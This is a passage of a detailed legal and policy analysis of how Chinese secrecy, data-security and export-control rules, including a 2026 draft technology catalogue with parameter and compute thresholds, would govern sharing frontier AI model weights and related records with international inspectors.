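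The developer's correspondence with its regulator is the hardest case, and the law firms' caution seems justified here. A letter about failed safety tests contains information the regulator generated. Article 64 does not clearly oblige the developer to protect that information, but the developer may have promised confidentiality and depends on the regulator's goodwill, so few companies would show such a letter to a foreigner without asking the regulator first.

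### Declarations compiled by the government

Under arms control agreements, governments usually make the declarations, not companies. If China declared its AI chips this way, officials would collect figures from operators and combine them, so the whole declaration would be information that state bodies had generated or obtained in performing their functions. The government could then treat it as a work secret, even if every operator was willing to disclose its own figures. Combining the figures might even make a sufficiently detailed national list a state secret.

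Work secrets are still much less of an obstacle than state secrets. Article 64 requires necessary protective measures, not absolute secrecy, so giving a declaration to a treaty body that has agreed to keep it confidential could comply. The law's ban on shipping secret material abroad applies only to state secrets.

The Civil Servant Law forbids officials to disclose work secrets, so they would need authorization to share them with inspectors. An official who had only a general instruction to cooperate would have good reason to refuse. If several ministries and provinces supplied the figures, each might expect to approve the release of its own part.

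Henan's rules show how such an approval might work. Before publishing information, a body must review it item by item and get its head's approval. A declaration covering 300 data centers could require 300 separate decisions. However, the rule covers publication and does not mention confidential reports to a foreign body.

The same rules limit what inspectors could gain from declassification. If declassified information meets the test for a work secret, officials must designate it as one, and nobody may publish it without the consent of the body that originally classified it. In Henan, an old list of computing sites could stop being a state secret but remain closed as a work secret, with no time limit. These are provincial rules, and other provinces may not have copied them.

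### Work secrets and large models in government

Government bodies also use AI models, and the information they enter can end up on a company's servers. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) address this. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, as a basic reference for government departments at every level.

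The guidelines tell departments to install "guardrails" that prevent staff from entering state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information into unclassified models. They do not define sensitive information but list it separately, so it presumably covers material that is neither a state secret nor a work secret. Departments must also guard against leaks when a model combines or links sensitive data. Secrecy controls apply from the time departments choose a model until they stop using it. Departments may introduce models into classified systems only gradually and under the national secrecy administration's requirements.

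If departments followed these rules perfectly, the general-purpose models that companies sell to everyone would contain no work secrets. Officials could then hardly object to an inspection of those weights because they contained government information. In practice, an official who pastes an unpublished memo into a chatbot may put a work secret into the provider's logs, and into later models if the provider trains on users' conversations.

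For general tasks, such as answering the public's questions, departments should use only commercial models that the developer has filed with the cyberspace authorities. For more complex work, such as supporting law enforcement or predicting market risks, the guidelines allow departments to train models on specialized data. Much of a police department's case data would probably count as work secrets, which may not enter an unclassified model. The department must either remove the secrets before training or build the model inside a classified system. If it trains an unclassified model on data that still contains work secrets, the weights may contain them too.

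Private companies may run these systems, since the guidelines encourage arrangements in which a company builds and operates the system and the government pays according to use. The guidelines also tell departments to keep and audit operating logs and to record the source, type and amount of data involved. A cloud provider could therefore hold government logs and commercial training logs in the same data center, and inspectors who wanted the full log would need permission from both the department and the other customers.

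The guidelines also ask each province to bring its government computing resources, models and datasets into a "unified ledger". For government systems, the ledger would give inspectors much of what they want from a chip inventory. It is also one of the clearest candidates for a work secret, because state bodies compile it in the course of their duties.

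## When would AI records count as important data or core data?

The rules on important and core data apply even to files that no official has marked or classified. They are based on the Data Security Law of 2021, which grades data by the harm a leak or misuse could cause. Under Article 21, a national coordination mechanism oversees the catalogues of important data, and each region and ministry draws up a detailed catalogue for its own field. The same article defines core data as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important matters of people's livelihood or major public interests.

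The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, narrow the general definition of important data. The data must concern a particular field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale, and its leak or misuse must be able to *directly* endanger national security or another protected interest. DLA Piper's *China's Free Trade Zone Negative Lists* (2026) still calls the definition "notoriously broad".

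Separate rules govern state secrets. Beijing's guide to identifying important data, for example, covers only data that is not secret. If officials classified a model's weights as state secrets, the State Secrets Law would apply instead of the procedures described here.

### How the national standard grades harm

Regulators grade data using a national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, which took effect in October 2024. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies by itself, but sector regulators must follow it in their catalogues. According to CISTEC, a Japanese center for information on trade controls that translated the main parts in 2024, drafters began a separate standard for identifying important data in 2021. They circulated three drafts in 2022 but never issued it, and its subject matter went into Annex G of GB/T 43697-2024 instead.

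The standard defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which plainly includes model weights. It then assigns a grade according to who or what a leak would harm, and how badly:

| What a leak or misuse would harm | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| The economy, social order or the public interest | Core | Important | General |
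| The rights of an organization or individual | General | General | General |

The first row matters most for AI because even the lowest degree of harm to national security makes data important. The standard's list of national security considerations is broad, and includes China's scientific and technological strength, key core technologies, international competitiveness in science and technology, export-controlled items and the security of AI. The theft of a model could therefore count as harm to national security if it weakened China's position in AI, even if nobody used the model in an attack.

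Under a note to the definition, data that affects only an organization itself or individual citizens is generally not important data. The weights of a small firm's customer-service model would therefore not qualify, even if losing them would ruin the firm.

### Weights under the criteria of Annex G

Under Annex G, once data meets the harm rule, the regulator considers 18 factors, lettered (a) to (r). Matching one is enough. Ten of them concern subjects such as territory, natural resources, nuclear sites, health and the protection of critical infrastructure. Weights would rarely match any of these unless the model had memorized sensitive data on the subject. The other eight need closer examination.

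| Factor | What it covers, in short | Fit with the unreleased weights of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Data that others could use in a military attack on China, or that reflects its reserves, mobilization or combat capacity | Possible if the model has strong offensive abilities |
| (c) | Data that directly affects market order, such as data supporting core operations in critical industries | Weak, unless such an industry depends on the model |
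| (d) | Data reflecting China's language, history, customs or national values | Weak for weights, better for a Chinese training set |
| (f) | Data bearing on scientific strength, international competitiveness or export-controlled items | Strong |
| (h) | Undisclosed attack methods, serious vulnerabilities and similar data useful for cyberattacks | Weak for weights, strong for a test report that describes vulnerabilities |
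| (o) | Undisclosed statistics and key companies' trade secrets, where they bear on matters such as industrial competitiveness | Strong |
| (q) | Other data that could affect security in a long list of fields, including AI | Arguable, because the wording is so open |
| (r) | Other data whose leak could seriously harm the economy, social order or the public interest | Depends on the harm |

Factor (o) fits a leading developer's unpublished weights fairly well. They are probably commercial secrets, and they clearly affect the competitiveness of China's AI industry. The standard does not define "key company", but the term presumably includes the country's main AI developers. A file's status as a commercial secret can therefore help to make it important data.

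Factor (f) has no express exception for public data, but leaking weights that anyone can already download causes no further harm, so open weights should fail at the first step. The release itself is more difficult, because if the weights were important data beforehand, posting them on a foreign website would be an export that needed approval. Chinese developers have released many strong models this way. Regulators have presumably not regarded most of those weights as important data, though they could take a stricter view of future models.

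Training data has to be judged separately because its grade depends on its contents. Public web pages are unlikely to qualify. Medical records or detailed maps might, and so might text that shows national values under factor (d). DLA Piper reports that Guangxi has applied similar wording to cross-border livestream shopping, where scripts and training materials can contain important data. If the same standard applies to AI training data, a large Chinese-language corpus could well qualify.

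Whether model weights count as core data depends on which part of the standard officials apply. The definition limits core data to important data of unusual coverage, precision, scale or depth that may directly affect *political* security, and the leak of an ordinary language model would seldom do that. The grading rule also covers serious harm to other key areas of national security, and any data that the responsible departments have assessed as core. Under that rule, weights would qualify if their leak seriously damaged China's position in AI. Officials could defend either reading. They would most likely reserve the core tier for a few models whose loss they considered a strategic setback, and weights that merely help a company compete would stay in the tier below.

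### The link with export control

Factor (f) covers data that concerns China's scientific and technological strength, affects its international competitiveness or relates to export-controlled items. Its examples include data reflecting major national achievements in innovation, and data on the design principles, process flow or production methods of items that China prohibits or restricts from export. Further examples are source code, chip layouts, technical schemes, important parameters, experimental data and test reports.

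It is unclear whether that string stands alone or belongs to the restricted items just before it. If it stands alone, source code and parameters can qualify whenever they affect competitiveness and meet the harm rule. If it belongs to those items, source code and parameters qualify as examples only when they concern something on an export list. As in the 2015 secrecy rules for science and technology, "parameters" is ambiguous and could include model weights.

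On either reading, the case for treating frontier model weights as important data would be stronger if the final version of the 2026 draft export catalogue restricted their export. The weights would then relate to a restricted technology and so fall within factor (f). The listing would also help satisfy the harm rule, because the standard includes export-controlled items among its national security considerations and general harm is sufficient. A regulator would then have little left to prove before notifying the developer that its weights were important data.

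An annex to Beijing's measures on data exports, *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）* (2026), gives reference rules for identifying important data. Row 38 lists data related to technologies in China's export catalogue as an example of important data. A catalogue entry for weights would therefore lead almost directly to important-data status for a Beijing developer's weights.

The argument has two weak points. First, a developer could argue that factor (f) doesn't cover technologies in the catalogue, because "export-controlled items" is a term from the Export Control Law and the catalogue belongs to the separate rules on technology exports under the Foreign Trade Law. This objection is not very convincing, because the examples in factor (f) use the catalogue's terms, "prohibited" and "restricted" exports. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University that translated the July 2025 catalogue, also counts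 it among the three major documents listing China's export-controlled items and technologies.

Second, Beijing has changed how its lists of data needing approval treat export-controlled AI data. The first list, Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024), included an entry in its AI part for data subject to export control or technology-export rules, with three catalogue numbers as examples. The next edition, *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, dropped that entry. Under a note in the new edition, the export laws govern such data. The city may want the commerce authorities alone to decide these cases, or it may have removed a duplicate. Since row 38 remains in the annex, a cautious developer would expect to need both an export license and a data security assessment.

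Listing model weights for export control would support treating them as important data, but weights can also be important data on competitiveness grounds even if no export catalogue lists them.

### What the catalogues and zone lists name

AI has no obvious sector, so it is unclear which sector's data catalogue would cover an AI developer's records. In transport, by contrast, rules that China's Ministry of Transport issued in June 2026 say that whoever manages a line of business also manages its data security. The ministry handles roads and waterways, and separate national bodies handle rail, aviation and post. An AI developer could fall under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) as a software company, under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as a provider of online services, and under a health or transport regulator because of its customers.

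The car industry also provides an example of a developed catalogue. According to Duan and colleagues, earlier car-data rules defined some categories only by the nature of the data, with no thresholds, so companies struggled to export even low-risk data that they had good business reasons to send abroad. *China unveils new auto data transfer rules* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the 2026 guide replaced this approach with 27 categories and 51 types of important data. AI developers have no equally precise guidance at the national level.

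The industrial rules come closer to covering AI records. According to Livingston and Nunlist's *Navigating China's new guidelines for exporting 'important data'*, a draft that MIIT issued in May 2024 listed "AI control programs, algorithms, source code, training model data, and data mining data". "Training model data" could mean data used to train a model or data that makes up a trained model. A later guide covers industries including software and IT services. MLex's summary of the guide, in *China unveils new standards for identifying important data in industrial sector* (2025), mentions data related to AI security, along with the core designs and source code of export-controlled technologies, but does not mention model weights.

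The most specific texts are the "negative lists" from free-trade zones, where local governments try out looser rules. Each list sets out the data that needs approval before it leaves China. In the sectors a list covers, companies may export other data freely once the authorities have confirmed that the list applies. DLA Piper considers these lists the clearest guidance so far on what important data is, because each entry combines a category with a description of the conditions.

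Beijing's list is the one that matters for AI. Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026) announced that the 2025 edition, issued in May 2026, extends the system from the free-trade zone to the whole city. Its part on AI training data has two entries for important data:

- high-value sensitive data from research and development that relates to the industry's competitiveness, including algorithm source code, key component data, control programs, "foundation model data" and test data
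- audio, images and text whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety

Beijing's 2025 list probably covers the weights of a general-purpose model when they are valuable enough to affect the industry's competitiveness. The list doesn't name weights, but its closest entry, "foundation model data" (基础模型数据), could easily include them. A note at the end of the same part of the list suggests otherwise, because it defines training data as the input samples used to train a model, and weights are the product of training. But the list expressly includes source code, which isn't an input sample either, so the note can't be a strict limit on the entry.

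For autonomous driving, the list also includes "algorithm parameters", along with algorithm files, source code and training data, where these affect China's technological strength or international competitiveness. In a modern self-driving system, those parameters would normally include a neural network's weights. This entry applies only to autonomous-driving companies, but it shows that Beijing's regulators already think learned parameters can be important data.

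The measures that accompany the list contain two further provisions that matter for AI. One covers AI training data, algorithm source code, key component data and control programs that may affect national security or the public interest. The other covers high-value sensitive data related to industrial competitiveness and applies to companies in every sector. A leading developer's unreleased weights would fit the second provision well.

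Few other places address AI this directly. Shanghai's list covers reinsurance, shipping, commerce and meteorology, and Zhejiang's covers business-to-business e-commerce and payment clearing. Under Shanghai's 2025 list, data from sectors it does not mention follows the national rules. A company such as Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, would also have to follow the national rules for its models, while Z.ai in Beijing has a local list to consult. These differences may not last, because Beijing's measures allow the city to adopt entries from other zones' lists after a risk assessment, and DLA Piper thinks the lists may influence regulators across the country.

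Chinese commentators have written little about weights in particular. Shan Boshen and Zuo Xiaodong (2024), cybersecurity scholars at the University of Science and Technology of China, expect the national standard to fill gaps in national security and help China respond to pressure over international data rules. Their abstract does not discuss AI models. Duan and colleagues went further in a 2024 law firm commentary on Beijing's first list, concluding that a competitive AI company may be exporting important data when it deploys its model abroad, and would then need a security assessment. They added that developing or testing a model with a foreign partner can count as exporting training data. The commentary is advice to clients, which tends to be cautious, but joint testing is close to what inspectors would want to do.

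### Reporting important data, and the 2024 exemption

A company has to identify and report its own important data. In the usual procedure, as Livingston and Nunlist describe it, the company audits its holdings and sends the regulator a spreadsheet or similar record listing the types of data, their grades and how it uses them. The regulator then confirms the grades or asks for changes. Officials have made clear that they do not expect to read the data itself, so a developer could report "unreleased model weights" without handing over a copy.

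Regional authorities then compile the results. In Shanghai and Beijing, city regulators put them into a catalogue of important data and file it with the office of the national coordination mechanism. Beijing gives priority to any standards that a sector regulator has issued, including those it has circulated only within the industry. As with secrecy-scope catalogues, outsiders may be unable to find out exactly what a sector regulator considers important.

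Companies have good reasons to hesitate before they report data as important. Once a regulator agrees that it is, the company must process it on systems with a high security rating (level 3 or above in China's multi-level protection scheme), conduct annual audits and obtain approval before any export. DLA Piper therefore advises companies to be careful about formal reporting, but urges them to map their data now.

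In March 2024 the CAC relaxed the rules on cross-border transfers. Under Article 2 of its new provisions, a company does not have to apply for a security assessment of important data unless a ministry or region has notified the company that the data is important or has publicly designated it as such. Livingston and Nunlist say some lawyers misread this to mean that companies could wait to be notified, because the sentence before it requires companies to identify and report important data. They cite an official in Tianjin who told companies to be "proactive".

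Article 37 of the 2025 regulations supports them. It repeats the exemption, but its wording refers to companies that have identified and reported their data under the rules and then received no notice. A developer that never reported anything is in a weaker position than one that reported its weights and received no notice.

None of these texts explicitly names the weights of general-purpose models. A developer in Hangzhou that has met its reporting duty and received no notice can therefore export its weights without a data security assessment, subject to the other regimes. But the rules can still cover weights, because the criteria are open-ended and the duty to identify important data applies before any catalogue exists. A regulator can also end the exemption by writing to a single company, without a new law or published list.

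Developers in Beijing would find it harder to argue that their weights are not important data. The city has published a list under which "foundation model data" can be important data, and officials could treat this as the public designation that Article 2 requires. A developer could reply that the phrase is too vague to designate weights, but it would take a considerable risk by handing them to a foreign inspector on that basis.

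An inspection agreement would probably force a decision on whether model weights are important data. Developers and regulators have little reason to raise the question now, because developers either publish their weights or keep them in China. A company about to show unreleased weights to foreigners would want a written answer from the regulator first, and the regulator would have a strong incentive to be cautious and choose the stricter grade.

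### The security assessment

The CAC's 2022 measures set out the steps of the security assessment for exports of important data:

1. The company assesses the risks of the transfer and prepares a contract or other binding document with the foreign recipient.
2. It applies through the provincial cyberspace office, which has five working days to check that the file is complete.
3. The CAC decides within seven working days whether to accept the application.
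4. The CAC carries out the assessment with other ministries and specialist bodies, normally within 45 working days, or longer if the case is complicated.
5. A company that disagrees with the result has 15 working days to request a second assessment, which is final.

The normal time limits add up to 57 working days, or more than 11 weeks. This would rule out inspections at short notice if each needed its own application. However, since the 2024 reform, approvals have been valid for three years, so a developer could seek one approval for a whole program of inspections. It would have to apply again if the purpose or scope of the transfer changed, or if the recipient began to use the data differently.

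The assessors consider whether the transfer is lawful, legitimate and necessary, how sensitive the data is, how well the recipient would protect it, and how the recipient country's laws affect its security. They also check whether the contract restricts onward transfers. An inspectorate that shared its findings with all member governments might find it hard to comply with such a restriction. A treaty could help show that the transfer was necessary, but the measures are written for commercial recipients and contain no separate procedure for an international body.

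By March 2025 the CAC had assessed 44 applications involving important data and rejected seven, about 16%, according to figures it published that April. The applications covered 509 data items, of which it cleared 325, or 64%. Companies therefore have a realistic chance of approval, but often do not get everything they ask for. The figures are a poor guide to how the CAC would treat frontier weights, because companies choose what to apply for and are unlikely to include their most sensitive data.

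The CAC would also be an unfamiliar partner for foreign negotiators. Cory describes it as both a state regulator and a Communist Party body, and notes that it has no publicly documented direct engagement with any US government agency. Its willingness to approve inspections would depend heavily on a decision by the political leaders above it.

Under the Data Security Law, a company that exports important data without the required assessment faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, the fine can reach 10 million yuan, and officials can suspend the company's business or revoke its license. Suspension or revocation would worry a large AI developer far more than the fine.

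Companies have no comparable published route for core data. Beijing's measures exclude it from the negative list and refer only to "stricter" management. If officials classified a model's weights as core data, its developer could not rely on the ordinary assessment to clear them for foreign inspectors and would probably need a decision from the central authorities.

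## How does the 2026 draft export catalogue treat frontier model weights?

In October 2026 two ministries proposed adding the most advanced AI models to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. If they adopt the draft, a company will need an export license to send unreleased frontier weights to a foreign inspectorate, even if it already has a data security approval. It won't be able to send the weights at all if it trained the model on core data. The controls won't cover weights that are already public.

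### Draft entries and a registration duty already in force

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the proposal on October 16 as Announcement No. 48 (2026). It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. A commerce ministry spokesperson said in a published interview, *商务部新闻发言人就修订〈中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录〉答记者问* (2026), that 14 of these would be prohibited exports and 26 restricted.

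The ministries took comments until November 15 and do not appear to have published a final version by early December. Until one takes effect, no one needs a license under the new entries, though the existing catalogue still applies.

The same announcement also created a registration duty, which took effect immediately and will last until the revised catalogue replaces it. Anyone exporting a technology named in the draft must first register on a commerce ministry website, even if the export was already under way. The duty applies when

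- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling intellectual property
- the exporter licenses technology held in China for use abroad
- a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology held in China
- the ministry specifically asks for registration

Exporters must report their own name and the recipient's, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

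Registration is not a license, since the announcement mentions no approval or waiting period. It also makes no exception for technologies that the final catalogue would prohibit. But the spokesperson said one purpose was to prevent potential export risks, so officials could presumably intervene if a registration worried them. They have let at least some exports through. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article from a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported a week after the announcement that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing.

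An inspection does not clearly match any of the four triggers for registration. A developer that sends its weights to a foreign inspectorate for testing does not transfer ownership, but it arguably licenses the model for use abroad. A careful developer would register, since the form requires little information and the ministry can demand registration anyway.

### The AI entries and their thresholds

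The AI entries fall into four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. 荣 (2026) sets out the main conditions in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗.

| Technology | Reported condition | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models that provide services after training on China's core data | Any size | Prohibited |
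| Large models that provide services after training on China's important data | Any size | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models | Any one of: at least 10^26 FLOP of computation; at least 2 trillion parameters; capabilities in the global top ten | Restricted |
| Agents | Several performance tests, such as choosing correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90% of the time | Restricted; prohibited for high-performing agents built specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defense or core government work |
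| Computing clusters | Technology for clusters of 10,000 or more accelerator cards, including fast interconnects, recovery from faults during distributed training, communication scheduling and combining different chips | Restricted |
| Chip design | Advanced processor, flash and memory designs, for instance those for manufacturing at 14 nanometers or below | Restricted |

The draft would also prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities.

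A frontier model needs to cross only one of the three thresholds in the third row. The computing threshold is fairly high. The 10,000-chip data center in the earlier compute-accounting example would take about 290 days to reach it.

A model can have more than 2 trillion parameters and still need far less training computation than the computing threshold. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the network for each token, or piece of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, 60 billion of them active for each token, on 40 trillion tokens. The run would take about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of the computing threshold, but the draft would still restrict the model because of its size.

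The ranking threshold is the hardest to apply, because it isn't clear which ranking counts or on what date. According to 荣, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is under the limit, but ranks in the top ten. A model restricted only by its rank could lose that restriction within months if other developers released enough better ones. A company planning an inspection would have to check the ranking again before each transfer.

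The draft probably covers the weights of restricted models, even though the spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls. A developer might argue that weights are such a product rather than a technology, since they are in a sense the product of training. But the ministry treats installing a restricted model abroad as a technology export, and installing a model means copying its weights. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise summarizes the draft as restricting exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

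The same thresholds should apply to checkpoints. Every checkpoint of a 2.5-trillion-parameter model has 2.5 trillion parameters, so even one from the first day of training would exceed the size threshold. If a smaller model crosses only the computing threshold, its later checkpoints might need an export license while its early ones don't.

The cluster entries cover the know-how for building and running large data centers. 荣 expects a company to need a license to export a complete plan for a 10,000-card center to the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to transfer the source code of its cluster-management software. The chip entries cover designs and custom manufacturing plans but not sales of finished chips. A chip inventory contains neither data-center know-how nor chip designs or manufacturing plans.

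### How training data determines the status of the weights

According to 玉渊谭天, the data entries limit the export of any model whose training raises national data security concerns, however few parameters it has. A small medical model trained on important data would therefore need a license, while a much larger one trained on harmless text might not.

This rule is stricter than derivative classification of state secrets, which depends on what the output contains. Under the draft catalogue, weights could be restricted solely because the developer used the data in training, even if nobody could extract a record from them. The ministries may have preferred this rule because a developer can document what data it used but would struggle to prove that a model has memorized nothing sensitive.

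The reported wording covers models that "provide services" after training. Read literally, the data entries do not cover a model that the developer has not yet offered to anyone, which may be the kind that interests inspectors most. But officials would be very unlikely to let a company export a model trained on core data just because it had no customers yet.

The 2024 exemption for data that no authority has designated as important may not cover models trained on that data, since nothing in the announcement extends it to them. A developer that relied on the exemption might therefore be able to export its data but not its model.

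A training set collected from the web contains billions of documents, and some may count as important data under lists like Beijing's. If a trace of important data were enough to require a license, almost any Chinese model could need one.

Further training can also bring a model under the controls. Suppose a hospital group downloads a small open model and trains it on patient records that count as important data. The original model stays outside the controls, but the group's version is restricted if the group uses it to provide a service. It is less clear whether the controls would cover a new model that another company trains on that version's answers, because those answers may contain none of the records.

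### Service through an API and deployment abroad

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreigners can use a Chinese model through an API (application programming interface) without the weights moving, because their software sends a question to the developer's servers and receives only an answer. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订〈中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录〉* (2026), the spokesperson said that such access would not count as exporting the model.

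| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight deployment on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Deploying a restricted model on local systems abroad | License required |
| Deploying a restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic license or similar relief possible |
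| Releasing restricted technology as open source | Automatic license or similar relief |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

With an automatic license, the exporter still has to file but can generally export as soon as it has done so, according to the ministry. The same relief would apply when Chinese companies build and run their own computing centers abroad, have chips manufactured there, do joint research using foreign resources or help write international standards.

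The ministry makes an exception to its test for on-device deployment, even though the weights leave China. It did not explain why, but it probably considers the small, compressed models that run on phones and laptops less sensitive than the originals.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the distinction would let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving the government more oversight of sensitive transfers. Foreign inspectors could also query a restricted model through its API without creating a technology export. They could not examine the weights that way, and the company would need a license to give them a copy to run abroad.

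### Kimi K3 and an unreleased model of the same size

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how much the draft's treatment of weights depends on whether they are published. 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) reported that the model had 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open model at the time. That count is 40% above the draft's size threshold. Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Moonshot released the model on July 16 and uploaded the full weights on July 27.

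The weights had therefore been public for 81 days when the ministries issued the draft. Under the exclusion for public technology, Moonshot could give an inspector a copy without a license, and the inspector could also download one. As under the secrecy rules, the exclusion does not clearly cover anything Moonshot did not publish.

Now suppose another company has a model of the same size that it has not released, and an international inspectorate asks for a copy to test on its own servers abroad. The file would be easy to move, since at one byte per parameter it would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single large disk. But because the model is over the size threshold and is not public, the company would need an export license once the draft takes effect. The relief for a developer's own cloud would not apply, because the servers would belong to the inspectorate. If the company had trained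 the model on core data, the ministry would probably treat the export as prohibited.

Some companies may already be in this position. 荣 says that Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and would not qualify for the exclusion for public technology.

The company could reduce the problem by changing where the test takes place. It could keep the weights in China and let the inspectors query them from abroad, or run the model on its own cloud in another country and apply for an automatic license. Inviting the inspectors to China would also avoid sending a copy abroad, but the know-how they take home would still be a problem.

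Under the draft, the company could apply for an automatic license to publish its weights, but would need an ordinary license to give them in confidence to one inspectorate. The ministries evidently want to protect open-source development and did not have inspections in mind. They could fix this odd result without rewriting the catalogue. The spokesperson offered relief for deployment on a company's own cloud "and similar" cases where the risk is relatively controllable, and a secure inspection facility could qualify.

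The spokesperson also promised more support for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for capacity building, sharing technology and making rules together. According to Cheung and Wang, 29 countries signed on as founding members of this Shanghai-based body in July 2026. Inspections that the organization arranged might qualify for this support, but the ministry has promised only easier exports, not an exemption.

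### Why restricted technology is not a state secret

Listing a technology in the export catalogue does not make it a state secret. The two ministries restrict exports of a whole category of technology, but a particular matter becomes a state secret only through a formal decision about it, and Announcement No. 48 contains no such decision.

Restricting the export of weights also has different consequences from classifying them as state secrets. A company may give restricted weights to customers in China, keep them on internet-connected servers and employ people without security clearance to work on them. It needs permission only to export them. If the draft made frontier weights state secrets, the ministry could hardly tell companies to keep using the same models to serve foreign customers over the internet. 玉渊谭天 similarly describes the controls as aimed at the act of exporting, not the technology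 itself.

A technology can be banned from export without being secret. The December 2023 edition of the catalogue lists public morals, human health and environmental protection among the grounds for a ban, along with national security. A technology banned to protect human health, for example, could already be described in textbooks.

Officials who restrict a model's export for national security reasons could cite the same reasons for classifying it, but that would require a separate decision.

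This catalogue also doesn't contain all of China's controls on technology exports. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, describes licensing under the catalogue and licensing under the Export Control Law as parallel systems that only partly overlap. The Export Control Law covers dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses. A developer would have to check both the catalogue and the law.

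### The ministry's reasons and the critics' concerns

The ministry says the controls are meant to prevent AI technology from spreading improperly or escaping human control. The spokesperson said that others could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure, defense and core government systems. If terrorists or other malicious groups obtained such code, the spokesperson said, it could endanger humanity as well as China. The controls are also meant to follow international practice and target no particular country.

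The claim about international practice has some support. Cheung and Wang describe an American rule of January 2025 that, much like the Chinese draft, would have required licenses to export advanced closed weights but not published ones. But the US government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it.

These safety concerns explain only part of the list. Fault recovery in a 10,000-card cluster and memory chip design have little to do with malicious code but would be valuable to a competitor. 荣 openly treats the draft as a matter of "technological sovereignty" and links it to Manus, an AI agent developed in China whose company moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and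 Manus announced in August that the deal was off. The draft's registration requirement, which is triggered by a change of owner or controller, would apply to a similar sale if the technology were still in China.

The main worry abroad is that China could cut off models that others depend on. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that losing these models would hurt the Chinese industry and could be even more devastating for the start-ups and research institutions that use them instead of American products. She thinks the government is making clear that it can stop the outflow of models, though it is not doing so now.

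Chinese accounts present the draft as routine and carefully limited. 玉渊谭天 reports that officials began preparing it in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Dacheng firm who took part, said that officials kept adjusting some of the AI conditions as the industry developed and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. They now want to know whether officials will issue clearer compliance instructions.

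Releases since October mostly support the reassuring account. In November, 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reported that Moonshot had recently published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and called it the world's largest open model. The release probably came after the draft. The state newspaper praised it and reported that Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide.

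Thorbecke's point still holds for future models. Once the draft takes effect, a company with a restricted model will need a license to publish it, even though the ministry intends to grant that license automatically. The ministry could later make the license harder to get.

### The summer 2026 debate on tiered control

The October draft followed months of argument about whether China should keep letting companies publish their best models. In May, the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on the subject. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers there:

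- companies would only have to file basic, general-purpose open-source technology with a regulator
- strategic and frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment
- core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed, or companies would open it only within a strictly controlled group

Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, suggested a list of models that companies may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of chemical or biological weapons, or whose published parameters could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the vulnerability criterion could cover most frontier models, since a model that writes good code can usually find flaws in code too.

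Officials were considering limits at about the same time. In its July report on the commerce ministry's talks with AI companies, The Straits Times cited two sources who said the limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models. Two sources said the limits might apply only to future models. Two also said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, which could exploit software vulnerabilities. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) describes the plans as also covering chip technology and key training data.

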